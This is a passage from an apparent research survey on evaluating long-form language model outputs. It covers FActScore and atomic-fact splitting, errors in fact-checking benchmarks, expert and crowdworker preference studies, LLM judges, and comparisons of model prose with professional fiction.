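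So K determines how far length can make up for inaccuracy in a model's score, and in practice researchers choose it without asking readers. In *VERISCORE* (2024), an automatic method, K is the median number of claims per answer among the models under comparison, so each model's score depends on the other models. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored the same biographies with several values of K. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. The value of 5 came from a comparison that included five versions of a model that answers in a few words. In the paper's main comparison, one training method had a small but significant advantage at K = 20, which was no longer significant at K = 23.

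Counting up to K also doesn't show whether a text includes the facts it should. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen. That biography could still reach any modest K.

General statements can also count toward the quota. Amatya and colleagues asked a model about the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. This answer scored 0.93 on an automatic measure of factuality. Among models that wrote long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points for biographies and 11 to 15 points for other factual requests. The true drop is probably smaller, because the filter also removed many relevant claims.

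### What splitting can break

The number of atomic facts in a text depends on who or what splits it. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites earlier work in which different splitting methods averaged between 20 and 33 claims per biography. It also shows how a claim can lose its meaning when it is taken out of its paragraph.

One example is the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", from a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. On its own, the sentence doesn't identify "she". Replacing the pronoun with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because an article about another Ann Jansson could seem to confirm the claim. The claim has to include "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

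Too much context, however, makes a claim harder to verify. If the claim also gives Jansson's date of birth and club, the annotator has to confirm those as well, and few articles about the medal will mention them. One wrong detail can then make the whole claim count as unsupported, even if the part that mattered was true. Gunjal and Durrett tested two common ways of adding context and found that, on average, about 6% of claims could have this problem. They recommend adding only enough to identify the person or event, and choosing details that many sources mention.

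Splitting a sentence can also lose its qualifications. "She was the first woman in her department to win the prize" may be true while the atomic fact "She was the first woman to win the prize" is false. Dropping "reportedly" can turn a rumour into a statement of fact. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between language models, found a related problem in whole texts, where the true facts that remain can mislead when caveats and conditions drop out.

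Even if a biography is split perfectly, checking each fact separately can't detect a false impression created by several true facts together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it describes no real person.

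To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee gave models Wikipedia passages about people with shared names and asked for biographies. Three annotators labelled 100 biographies from each of three models. They first checked each fact separately. They then grouped the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checked each group against one person's page:

| Model | Facts checked separately | Facts checked against one person's page |
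|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The stricter check reverses the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama copied more from the passages, which helped its score when each fact was checked separately, but it mixed up people more often. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the gap would be smaller for an ordinary set of people.

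The order of events can mislead in the same way. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, used a language model to rewrite 1,303 summaries of stories and television episodes with the same events in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If the summary puts her going out with John first, that seems to have provoked the violence. They measured how often a method scores an honest summary above a misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. An automatic version of FActScore did so 50% of the time, and the same language model did so 64% of the time when it judged each summary as a whole. Thomson and Reiter's Context label covers similar cases in basketball reports.

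### "Not supported" does not mean "false"

A "not supported" label means annotators found nothing in the chosen source to support the claim. In the terms of Belz and colleagues' taxonomy, FActScore measures Relative Factual Accuracy, with Wikipedia as the source, not Factual Truth.

Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts from PerplexityAI that had been labelled unsupported. A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven conflicted with a page as a whole, often because the page would have mentioned the fact if it were true, as with an actor's part in a famous film. Five were matters of opinion, and three were annotators' mistakes. They also searched the wider web for 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had written about little-known people, and found support for three. One was the title of Hibo Wardere's memoir, which was missing from Wikipedia but listed in Google Books.

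Amatya and colleagues found a much larger gap when they had software check the same claims against both web search results and the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. For Llama 3.1 8B, roughly a third of the claims without support in Wikipedia therefore had support elsewhere, compared with one in ten in Min and colleagues' sample. Filler probably explains part of the difference, since a general statement about garden designers is easy to confirm on the web but won't appear in an article about one designer. The software may also have missed some evidence because it compared claims with short passages of the article.

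Some researchers avoid the ambiguity by labeling contradicted claims and undecided ones separately. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,913 claims that eleven models made when answering questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against pages from a list of trusted sites, as of a stated date. They found support for 929 claims and evidence against 250, and left 559 undecided. The rest were opinions or other statements that can't be true or false.

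A score with only two labels doesn't show how much the models' accuracy depends on undecided claims. Accuracy is 53% if those claims count as errors, 79% if they are left out, and 86% if they all turn out to be true.

Niwa and colleagues also labeled a claim by the evidence found when one annotator found evidence for or against it and the others found none, because an unsuccessful search proves little. Their careful annotation cost about $7.50 per claim, while Min and colleagues paid 10 to 15 cents per fact.

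### Checking the fact-checkers

Wei and colleagues built an automatic checker called SAFE, in which a language model searches Google for evidence on each fact. Its verdicts matched Min and colleagues' human labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Wei and colleagues then re-examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and found SAFE right in 76 and the human annotators right in 19.

The comparison was uneven, which weakens the evidence that SAFE was the better checker. The annotators' instructions limited them to Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could use the whole web. An annotator who correctly reported that Wikipedia didn't support a true claim would therefore count as wrong. The audit also covered only disagreements, so it could not reveal facts that both SAFE and the annotators had misjudged.

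SAFE makes some mistakes because it checks claims against only the short extracts that Google shows with its results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE rejected the claim that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. Amatya and colleagues found that *VERISCORE* also tends to reject supported claims. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand, and on the claims where they agreed, *VERISCORE* was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims, a kappa of 0.50.

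Some labels in established test sets are also wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a document, a statement and a human label. Four language models checked every example, and the researchers re-examined 344 where a model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that seemed sound. They judged 117 labels (6.7% of the total) wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) ambiguous. These are minimum figures, because the researchers did not recheck labels that all four models accepted.

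Better annotators wouldn't solve everything, because some examples are ambiguous. In one, a reader has to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In another, the figure is 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the statement. Fixing the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved a small model built for fact-checking from second place to fifth out of nine.

People who check text against a source also overlook errors, as the *STORYSUMM* freelancers did. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model flagged possible errors in summaries that people had already annotated, and annotators reviewed them. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131.

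*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for human checking. Specialists with PhD-level expertise checked claims in long AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The claims included 143 with known answers, and the researchers had planted errors in 120 of these. Although the specialists knew that hidden tests affected their pay, they judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, which means they accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. Calling all 143 unsupported would have scored 84%.

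The specialists did much better when they reviewed a machine's verdicts and reasons. In the first round, the machine was right about 73% of the test claims, and the specialists' accuracy rose to 80%, higher than either had managed alone. They corrected four out of five of their wrong answers when the machine was right, and usually kept their right answers when it was wrong. After two more rounds with stronger checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%, though part of the gain may come from familiarity, since they judged the same claims each time.

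The remedy for a wrong label depends on its cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes among ambiguous claims, lasting differences between annotators, and lapses such as those caused by tiredness. Asking the same annotator again may catch a lapse, and adding more annotators can average out personal differences. Neither helps if a claim is so unclear that everyone misreads it the same way.

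### What newer models score

A FActScore is hard to interpret without knowing which system computed it. Min and colleagues' two automatic checkers gave GPT-4's biographies scores of 73.1% and 59.9%. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) used freely available models to split and check the same biographies and got 50.1%. All three versions ranked ten models in nearly the same order, so they are more useful for ranking models than for estimating how much of a text is true.

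Studies from 2026 still find many errors in long answers. On the common test that Amatya and colleagues used, web searches supported 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's claims in biographies and 62% of those in other factual answers, but that is a small model from 2024. In *DeepFact*, 27% of the claims without planted errors were unsupported. The researchers chose important and risky claims, so the share of unsupported claims in a whole report may well be lower.

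In Niwa and colleagues' study, 21% of the claims that annotators could judge true or false were false. Among these claims, 22% of those that directly answered the question were false, the same share as among supplementary details. Both studies probably used answers from early 2026 or before, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

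## Experts choosing the better of two long answers

A count of supported facts doesn't show which of two answers would be more helpful to the person who asked, so researchers often ask people to choose the better one. Most have used crowdworkers, who may not know the subject well enough to notice errors. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) instead hired subject experts for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* and had them explain every choice.

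### Thirteen experts and 140 pairs of answers

The questions came from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for questions to historians. The researchers picked 20 questions in each of seven fields. For 75 of the 140 questions, they paired a highly upvoted human answer with one by GPT-3. For the other 65, they paired a highly upvoted human answer with a less popular one, as a check. All the questions were newer than GPT-3's training data, so that data could not have included the human answers.

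The researchers wanted three experts per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it. They tried out 35 freelancers, but only 13 qualified and were willing to continue. For each pair, the expert chose the better answer, said whether the choice was difficult and wrote a paragraph of reasons. This took 15 to 30 minutes per question and paid $3.25, so the 260 judgments cost $845.

| Field | Experts | Questions with a GPT-3 answer | GPT-3 preferred | Fleiss' kappa |
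|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 53.3% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 50% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 90% | – |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 60% | – |
| History | 3 | 15 | 24.4% | 0.65 |

Xu and colleagues report that experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time. That figure is the unweighted average of the percentages for seven fields, so the 10 judgments in law count as much as the 45 in history. If every judgment counts equally, the figure is 54% (78 of 145), which is too close to half to show a preference.

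The figures for single fields are also unreliable. The 90% in law means that one expert chose GPT-3 nine times out of ten, which doesn't show whether GPT-3 was good at law or the expert liked its style.

Kappa for agreement between experts ranges from 0.40 to 0.65. If experts pick each side about equally often, two of them choose the same answer for roughly 70% to 82% of pairs. They agreed more when humans had written both answers.

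### A Reddit answer as the human baseline

The human answers compared with GPT-3's came from volunteers writing for strangers. The experts often disagreed with the upvotes, which measure popularity. They preferred the highly upvoted human answer to the less popular one 62.4% of the time overall, and no more than half the time in physics and technology. Like the Reddit stories that Clark and colleagues used, these answers are a weak human baseline.

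Length may also explain part of the pattern. In history, where experts preferred the human answers by a wide margin, those answers averaged 356 words and GPT-3's averaged about 85. In economics and law, where experts preferred GPT-3's answers by a wide margin, its median answers were 105 and 112 words long, compared with 66 and 73 for the human answers in the collection. But GPT-3's answers were also longer in biology, where the experts were almost evenly split.

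A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68% of the time across the whole collection. The best automatic metric, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, reached 69%. Experts may not like length for its own sake, because a longer answer has room to explain more.

In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) used a much stronger human baseline. Doctoral students and researchers wrote 108 questions about recent science and answered them with citations, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with those of three systems, and no expert judged answers to their own questions. GPT-4o without a search engine beat the human answers in 32% of comparisons and lost in 54%. The OpenScholar system, which searches scientific papers before it writes, won 51% with a small model and 70% with GPT-4o.

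OpenScholar's answers were two to two and a half times as long as the human ones. For 50 questions, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar's answers to about 333 words, close to the human average. Experts preferred the shortened answers to the human ones or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full answers, so extra length was not the main reason for the preference. But a shortened answer may still cover more than a human answer of the same length, and coverage was the reason experts mentioned most.

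These experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, far less than Xu's experts did. They hardly had time to look up the sources, which may have helped GPT-4o when it answered without search. In separate tests, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% of those it cited in biomedicine did not exist.

### What experts and crowdworkers gave as reasons

Xu and colleagues analysed 50 explanations their experts gave for their choices and 50 given by crowdworkers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was a deciding reason 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowdworkers. An answer is complete if it deals with every part of the question and includes what a reader needs to understand it. The crowdworkers more often chose an answer for its conciseness or specific detail, which anyone can judge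 without knowing the subject. Both groups most often chose an answer because it was easy to follow.

The comparison probably exaggerates how differently the experts and WebGPT's crowdworkers think. The two groups judged answers to different questions, written by different models. The experts' form also asked whether each answer contained false information and covered every aspect of the question, while the crowdworkers could skip the explanation. The experts wrote more than three times as much, so they had more room to mention each kind of problem.

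Still, some of the experts' comments required knowledge that few crowdworkers have. For example, an expert rejected one popular human answer because it suggested that blood thinners help break down clots, which they don't.

Completeness is hard to judge because a wrong claim can make an answer seem more complete. When asked why people go bald on top but not at the sides, GPT-3 gave hormones and sun exposure as causes, while a person gave a single theory about hormones and scalp tension. The expert chose GPT-3's answer because it covered more causes, but noted that neither answer mentioned genes. Sun exposure is not an accepted explanation for this kind of baldness, so the expert may have credited GPT-3's answer for a cause that should have counted against it.

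### How experts can agree on everything except the winner

One physics question was how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once. One answer compared sound to waves on the sea. One expert rejected it because sea waves and sound waves move differently, while another chose it because the comparison made the idea easy to grasp. Both points are reasonable, and each expert might have accepted the other's.

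A made-up example shows how far this can go. Suppose two experts score a pair of answers from 1 to 5 and give exactly the same scores:

| | Factuality | Completeness | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The first expert gives factuality 60% of the weight and the other two qualities 20% each, so answer A gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.2 and answer B gets 3.6. The second expert gives ease of understanding 60% and the others 20% each, so answer A gets 3.0 and answer B gets 4.4. The experts choose different answers even though they agree on every score and neither has made a mistake.

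In this example, an expert prefers A if they give factuality more than one and a half times the weight they give ease. If half of the available experts weight factuality that heavily and half do not, hiring more of them will not settle which answer is better.

Experts can also choose the same answer for different reasons. Two biologists preferred the same explanation of how sperm cells form. One wrote that the two answers said almost the same thing but the chosen one had a clearer example, while the other thought the rejected answer lacked necessary detail.

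### One choice or several scores

Xu and colleagues conclude that an overall score for a long answer is not meaningful and that researchers should measure qualities such as factuality and completeness separately. A developer who learns only that experts preferred answer B can't tell whether to work on the facts or the prose. Separate scores also let readers apply their own priorities. A doctor might look only at factuality, and a teacher might care more about how easy the answer is to understand.

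A person picking a chatbot, or a company deciding which version to release, still needs to know which is better overall. With separate scores, whoever combines them has to decide how much each one counts. A plain average is one such decision, since it counts them all equally. In the example, B would win on a plain average, 4.0 to 3.7.

A list of qualities can also omit something important. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared pairs of research reports and chose the better one, with at least three experts judging each pair. The study used these choices to capture preferences that are hard to put into fixed criteria.

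When the budget allows, collecting both an overall choice and separate scores from the same people seems best, because researchers can then work out what each person's choice depended on.

### Planted errors, short answers and bad grammar

Asking people for an overall choice is most worrying if they let good style outweigh false content. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested this with deliberately flawed answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, while others had factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and each kind was written at about 100 and about 50 words. They checked and edited the answers by hand. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress, and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

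Wu and Aji had 377 crowdworkers compare pairs of answers and choose the better one or call a tie. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries did the same for a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji call this second group experts, but its members were not specialists in the topics of the answers.

The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every version starts at 1000, gains points when it wins and loses points when it loses. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result:

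expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A tie counts as half a win. These are the ratings for some of the versions:

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Spelling mistakes, about 100 words | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammar mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
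| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

Crowdworkers penalised brevity more than factual errors. By the formula, the long answer with major errors would score 58% against the short correct one and 51%, almost a draw, against the one with bad grammar. By the experts' ratings, the same long answer would score only 31% against the short correct one and 22% against the one with bad grammar. The paper's abstract warns that raters favour answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones, which describes the crowdworkers but not the experts. The experts' ratings are less precise because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

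Wu and Aji then asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. Asking about a quality separately is only useful if the judge can detect it. The separate questions hardly helped the crowdworkers, who rated short correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955. They did help GPT-4 as a judge. In its overall choices, GPT-4 had placed long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, but it reversed that order when judging accuracy separately.

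A confident tone makes false statements harder to detect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either with authority or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. They had crowdworkers mark whether each answer contained errors and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the confident answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

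Hosking and colleagues also found that scores for separate qualities moved together. They sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. This made the answer irrelevant but no less true, yet the crowdworkers marked it down for factuality as well. The crowdworkers may have decided the answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

### Near-experts and deep experts

By 2026, experts were often comparing long reports with citations, written by "deep research" systems that search and read many sources first. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, read reports from six such systems. In each task, an expert awarded gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports on the same computer science question, with ties allowed. A task took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts did each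 of the 200 tasks, which gave 600 pairs of reports to compare.

The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. Cases where one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner count as disagreements. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, because only 45% of pairs were disagreements. Full credit could produce the 82.9% figure, which would mean that the experts chose opposite winners for about 17% of pairs.

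Agreement also depended on how similar the systems were. It was 73% for a strong system against a weak one, but 55% for two strong ones.

The researchers next tested how much the depth of expertise matters. In the near-expert setting, four of the experts each picked five existing questions that fell within or near their own area. In the deep-expert setting, all five wrote five new questions each, on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. In both settings they ranked the reports and also judged separate qualities. The researchers compared their verdicts with those of an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

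| What the judge and the experts assessed | Agreement with near-experts | Agreement with deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance of the paragraphs | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations fully support the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Whether each citation is relevant to its claim | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for someone who knows the topic deeply. This is plausible, since a specialist may notice a missing paper that neither the judge nor a researcher in a neighboring field would expect. But the evidence is weak, because the overall figures come from only 60 and 75 pairs, and chance could easily produce a gap of 7.7 points. The questions and one of the six systems also differed between the settings. For relevance, the judge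 agreed more often with the deep experts than with the near-experts, although the rank correlation was slightly higher for near-experts.

In a follow-up on relevance, the researchers showed the experts 151 passages on which they and the judge had disagreed, with the judge's reasons where available. Near-experts and deep experts insisted on their own verdict about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. In the other cases, near-experts were more likely to accept that the judge was right, while deep experts tended to call the matter subjective.

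The experts also weighted qualities differently, as in the made-up example. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. The judge's coverage scores matched near-experts' overall preferences only 25% of the time but matched their coverage scores 58% of the time. Overall preferences are therefore a poor test of whether a judge measures one quality well.

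Overall preferences are more useful for ranking the systems, but one system can still distort the result. The judge ranked a system called Elicit second and the experts ranked it fifth, possibly because the researchers had changed the format of its reports. Without Elicit, the rank correlation between the judge and the experts rose from 0.40 to 0.70.

### Preferences from votes and from language models

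Experts are too expensive for very large collections. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) gathered 1.3 million preferences on about 300,000 questions from existing sources. Most of the raw material came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. An answer counted as preferred if it had a higher score than an earlier one, because it had had less time to collect votes. The voters never had to compare the two answers, and some may not have read both.

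The researchers automatically scored a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities and tested how well these scores predicted the preferred answer. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Factuality had a weight of only 0.05. This fits the finding that ordinary readers often overlook false statements, but it may be partly due to poor measurement. The factuality scores came from a version of *VERISCORE*, which often marks supported claims as unsupported, and noisy scores predict poorly even when the quality matters to readers. Relevance had a negative weight (−0.31), probably because its score overlaps with the others, so this result does not show that readers dislike relevant answers.

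This simple formula picked the preferred answer 68% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human preference, it chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to choose the longer answer when it disagreed, while Llama 4 Scout chose longer and shorter answers almost equally often.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-4o's accuracy by only half a percentage point. But many verdicts can flip without changing accuracy, if as many become right as become wrong. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research proposals, measures how often a judge gives the same verdict after a swap. For overall quality, GPT-4o did so only 45.0% of the time, and ten other judges did so 70.6% to 92.5% of the time. Researchers can reduce this problem by running every comparison in both orders.

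Newer language models used as judges can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose the same research report as an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts chose the same report 58% of the time. The test had only ten pairs of reports, with five experts judging each pair, and the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5's agreement rate was 54% to 80%.

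A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without knowing more than they do. Suppose each expert independently sides with the majority view 70% of the time. Two experts then agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, the figure in the study. A judge that always follows the majority view would agree with each expert 70% of the time, even where most of them had missed the same error.

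## Readers and writing experts comparing model prose with professional prose

Many of the human texts in the comparisons so far came from amateurs, such as people posting stories or answers on Reddit, so beating them didn't show that a model could beat a trained writer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave literary writers and language models the same briefs, then asked writers and ordinary readers which passages were better. Whether the judges preferred the models' passages depended on which group was judging and how the researchers had prepared the models.

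### Writers and models imitating famous authors

The human passages came from 28 writers, 27 of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts, the main American degree in creative writing. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second account of the experiment, almost all had published fiction in literary magazines. For each passage, which could be up to 450 words, a writer imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Ernest Hemingway or Sally Rooney. The brief contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the passage's intended content. The writers chose which authors to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 passages.

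The researchers prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the same brief as the writers. They also bought the books of 30 living authors from the list and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work.

The same 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own passages. The lay judges were 516 college graduates from the research platform Prolific. Three experts and about 20 lay readers judged each pair of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine, in random order and without knowing which was which. They chose which passage was better written and which came closer to the author's style. For the style question, they also saw the author's original.

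| Question | Model | Judges | Odds ratio | Model's passage chosen | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Prompted | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Quality | Prompted | Lay readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | Lay readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Style | Prompted | Experts | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Style | Prompted | Lay readers | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
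| Style | Fine-tuned | Experts | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Style | Fine-tuned | Lay readers | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. If p is the probability that a judge chooses the model's passage, they equal the odds of choosing it, p / (1 − p), divided by the odds of choosing the human one, (1 − p) / p:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

When p is 0.74, the odds are 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85, and squaring them gives about 8.1. So experts chose the fine-tuned model's passage for style almost three times as often as the human one, rather than eight times. The paper describes "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing over prompted models, but by the same formula experts chose the human passage only 2.5 to 2.8 times as often. The formula also gives the table's percentages for prompted models.

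The margins look larger in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's account. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of the quality comparisons with prompted models, but preferred the models' writing in 62% of those with fine-tuned ones. Each result is the majority vote of three experts, so a two-to-one split counts as a full win.

### Why experts and lay readers disagreed

Lay readers slightly preferred the prompted models' writing to professional prose, but experts rejected it. Their written reasons suggest why they disagreed. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. On the form, all judges were asked to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, which models are good at. A question about originality might have produced a different result.

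Lay readers leaned towards the model in general but agreed little on when it had done well, so their kappa was close to zero. As with the English teachers' grammar scores for GPT-2, this low agreement doesn't cast doubt on the overall result.

The experts largely agreed with one another, since a kappa of 0.67 with a 58% share implies that all three chose the same way on about three quarters of the pairs. This agreement makes their preference for fine-tuned text less certain than it looks, because the result must have depended heavily on which passages the researchers used. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human passages for that author. If the 90 pairs were independent, a majority vote of 62% would have a 95% range of about 52% to 72%. If the three pairs that shared a model's passage always went the same way, there would effectively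 be only 30 pairs, and the range would be about 45% to 79%, which includes an even split. The paper's intervals account for each reader judging many pairs, but not for the reuse of the 30 passages.

The evidence for the lay readers' preference is stronger. With all judges pooled, the model won more than half the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors. If it had an even chance of doing so for each author, a result at least this strong would occur less than once in a million studies. Lay readers supplied 21 of the 24 judgments on each pair, so the pooled result mostly reflects their preference.

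The fine-tuned model also had help that the writers did not. It had trained on an author's books, while the writers' brief contained 20 excerpts. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct the model's passages for grammar, typing errors, awkward phrasing and lapses of logic, and the paper mentions no such edit of the human ones. They regenerated any passage that left out part of the content or copied the original. The results show how well a model can write with this help, which differs from what someone gets by typing a request into a chatbot.

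The paper attributes the experts' change of mind to fine-tuning's removal of machine habits such as clichés. Experts did tend to reject the prompted passages that a detection program scored as more machine-like. But cliché density accounted for only 16% of that link, and all three measured style features together accounted for 25%, so most of the link remains unexplained.

### Fourteen tests of creativity

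A preference doesn't show what the losing text lacked, so Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) used a fixed list of yes/no questions in *Art or Artifice?*. They started from the Torrance Test, a standard psychological test that scores creative thinking on fluency (producing many ideas, not grammatical language), flexibility, originality and elaboration. Eight people who taught, studied or practised creative writing proposed ways to look for each quality in a short story. The researchers sorted the 126 suggestions into 14 groups and wrote one question for each.

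They then took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, each between 1,000 and 2,400 words. GPT-4 reduced each story to a one-sentence plot, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from that sentence. The models' stories were too short, so the researchers had the models expand them in up to 20 rounds, until each was within 200 words of the original. Ten new experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers, judged the 48 stories without being told who had written them. Three experts answered all 14 questions about each story and gave their reasons.

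| Question, shortened | *New Yorker* stories passed | Best model passed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fictional world believable to the senses? | 94% | 58% | 0.33 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 92% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 92% | 44% | 0.40 |
| Does it have a subtext? | 89% | 11% | 0.66 |
| Is its form original? | 64% | 8% | 0.41 |
| Are the characters suitably complex? | 61% | 17% | 0.31 |

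Across all 14 tests, the *New Yorker* stories had a pass rate of 84.7%, compared with 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. Experts also ranked the *New Yorker* story first in its group of four 89% of the time. Agreement between experts on individual questions averaged a kappa of 0.41, and their counts of how many tests each story passed correlated at 0.69. Some of that correlation must come from the large gap between the magazine's stories and GPT-3.5's.

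The tests are more informative than a vote because they show that models came closest to professional writers on setting and pace and fell furthest behind on subtext and form. They also reflect a particular taste. The eight experts refined their ideas on a sample story from *The New Yorker* while devising the tests, and stories from the same magazine then passed nearly all of them. A gripping thriller might fail the tests of form and subtext.

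The models and the human authors also faced different tasks. The authors had developed their own ideas, and an editor had chosen their stories over many other submissions. The models got one sentence and then instructions to make the story longer, which invites padding. The study shows that a one-line prompt to a 2023 model did not produce magazine fiction, but it can't show how a trained writer would have done with the same sentence. Chakrabarty and colleagues made that comparison two years later with shorter passages, and their experts also preferred the human writing when the models were only prompted.

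### What happens when readers see a label

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how far authorship labels change readers' choices. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people chose which of two versions matched a given style better:

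| What readers saw | GPT-4's version chosen |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Labels swapped | 61.5% |

The texts were identical, so the labels alone moved the result by 13.7 percentage points. With correct labels, GPT-4's small lead became a rough tie. The human label also named Queneau, so some of the effect may come from his fame. The labels shifted the judgments of thirteen language models given the same task by 34.3 points, so researchers need to hide authorship from LLM judges too.

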